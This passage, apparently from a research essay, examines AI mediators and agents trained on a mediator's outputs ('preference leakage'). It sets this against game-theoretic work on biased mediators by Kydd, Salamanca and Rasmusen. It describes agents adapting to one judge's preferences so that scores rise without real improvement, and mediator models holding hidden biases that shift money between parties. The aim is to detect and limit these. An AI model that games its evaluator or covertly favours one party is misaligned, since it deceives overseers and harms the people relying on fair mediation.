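Learning from a mediator can also make an agent better. It may learn to give dates, attach evidence and answer the other side's objections, which would help any mediator. Ng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on complaint handling with SFT and DPO, and it matched or surpassed much larger models on several outcomes. When a developer has trained an agent for a particular judge, nobody can tell from that judge's scores alone whether the agent has improved in this way or adapted to the judge's preferences. The gain is probably real if it is just as large with unrelated mediators, but a gain that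 appears mainly with the mediator the agent imitated is a sign of leakage.

A mediation service could reduce the advantage of training an agent on the mediator's outputs by not announcing which model will handle a dispute, or by changing models often. Either measure would also make it harder for honest parties to check the mediator's lineage before agreeing to use it.

### When a known bias helps

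Some political scientists conclude that bias can make a mediator more useful. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gives the best-known argument. A mediator often has to persuade one side to make a concession by warning that the other side will fight. If the mediator only wants peace, it has a reason to give this warning whether or not it is true, so neither side should believe it. But the warning is believable if the mediator favors the side it is warning, because it would want that side to hold out if the opponent were bluffing.

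Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathized with Britain, and Argentina's leaders did not believe the warning, although it was true. In 1999 a Russian envoy persuaded Serbia's leader to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Kydd attributes the success to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia.

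Kydd's 2002 working paper of the same title sets out the model in full. Party 1 demands a share x of whatever is in dispute, and party 2 can accept, refuse or fight. The mediator has imperfect information about whether party 2 is likely to fight. It values the outcome at m·x and loses utility if war breaks out, so a positive m means it favors party 1. Its reports to party 1 are credible only if m lies between two positive limits. Below the lower limit, the mediator would always advise restraint to avoid war. Above the upper limit, it would encourage a large demand even when it expected party 2 to fight.

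Party 2 may accept such a mediator even though it favors party 1, because refusing could look like an attempt to hide weakness. In this model, mediation can also make war more likely. If party 1 was already going to make a large concession, a credible report that party 2 is weak may lead party 1 to demand more.

Later work narrows the argument. Kydd (2006) studies mediators who try to build trust between two parties and finds that a mediator biased toward either side is ineffective in a single encounter, though wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, build on Kydd's 2003 model and argue that democratic mediators are more credible partly because their media are more likely to expose a deception. Both arguments rely on the mediator having something to lose, which is true of a model only if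 its owner has something to lose.

Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, reviews the replies to Kydd, including a similar model by Rauchhaus, with a different definition of bias, in which impartial mediators do better than biased ones. In Salamanca's own model, the mediator gathers private information from one party and gives the other a recommendation, following a plan that both parties know and that the mediator can't abandon. For most parameter values, the mediator's bias makes no difference to the outcome. It matters when the parties' interests conflict strongly but the informed party is unlikely to gain by lying. In that case, a mediator that favors the informed party protects it by passing on nothing, so mediation fails, while a mediator that favors the other party can succeed.

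A strategic mediator biased in the same direction as an informed expert can still improve the expert's communication with a decision maker, provided that the expert could already convey some information without the mediator.

*Biased Mediation*, another theoretical paper, comes closest to the payment example. It finds that when the parties have significant private information, they accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too high, and that this mediator can then be as effective at promoting peace as an unbiased one. The finding is about whether the parties settle and doesn't imply that they settle on equal terms.

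### Whether the theory fits a hidden bias

These theories only partly fit preference leakage. Kydd's mediator wants a certain outcome and may lie to get it. A model that rewards its student's style may not care who wins and may report its honest assessment. Its warnings would then not have the credibility problem that Kydd's biased mediator solves.

A mediator's known bias could still make some of its statements more informative. Suppose a fair mediator tells an agent that its case is weak in 80% of weak cases and 20% of strong ones. A mediator that favors the agent says so less often, in 70% of weak cases and 10% of strong ones. If weak and strong cases are equally common, the warning is correct 80% of the time from the fair mediator and 87.5% of the time from the favorable one. An agent that knows the mediator favors it should therefore take bad news from that mediator more seriously than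 the same news from a fair one.

None of this works if the agent doesn't know about the mediator's bias. In Kydd's model, the parties know the mediator's preferences when they accept it, and in Salamanca's they know its plan. A language model with fixed weights follows a fixed plan in a sense, but the parties can't read that plan from the weights, and they usually don't know the model's training history. A hidden bias therefore lacks the credibility that makes a known bias useful, but it can still shift money from one side to the other.

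Hiding a bias may also hurt the party it was meant to help. Rasmusen (2008), in *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model*, studies someone who uses an intermediary to collect and pass on information. That person does best when they cannot secretly influence the intermediary, or when they are certain to be caught doing so. A chance of being caught may not help. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that owns a mediator and sells agents. If rivals know that the developer could favor its own agents undetected, they may refuse to use even a fair mediator, so the developer would benefit from letting outsiders inspect the mediator.
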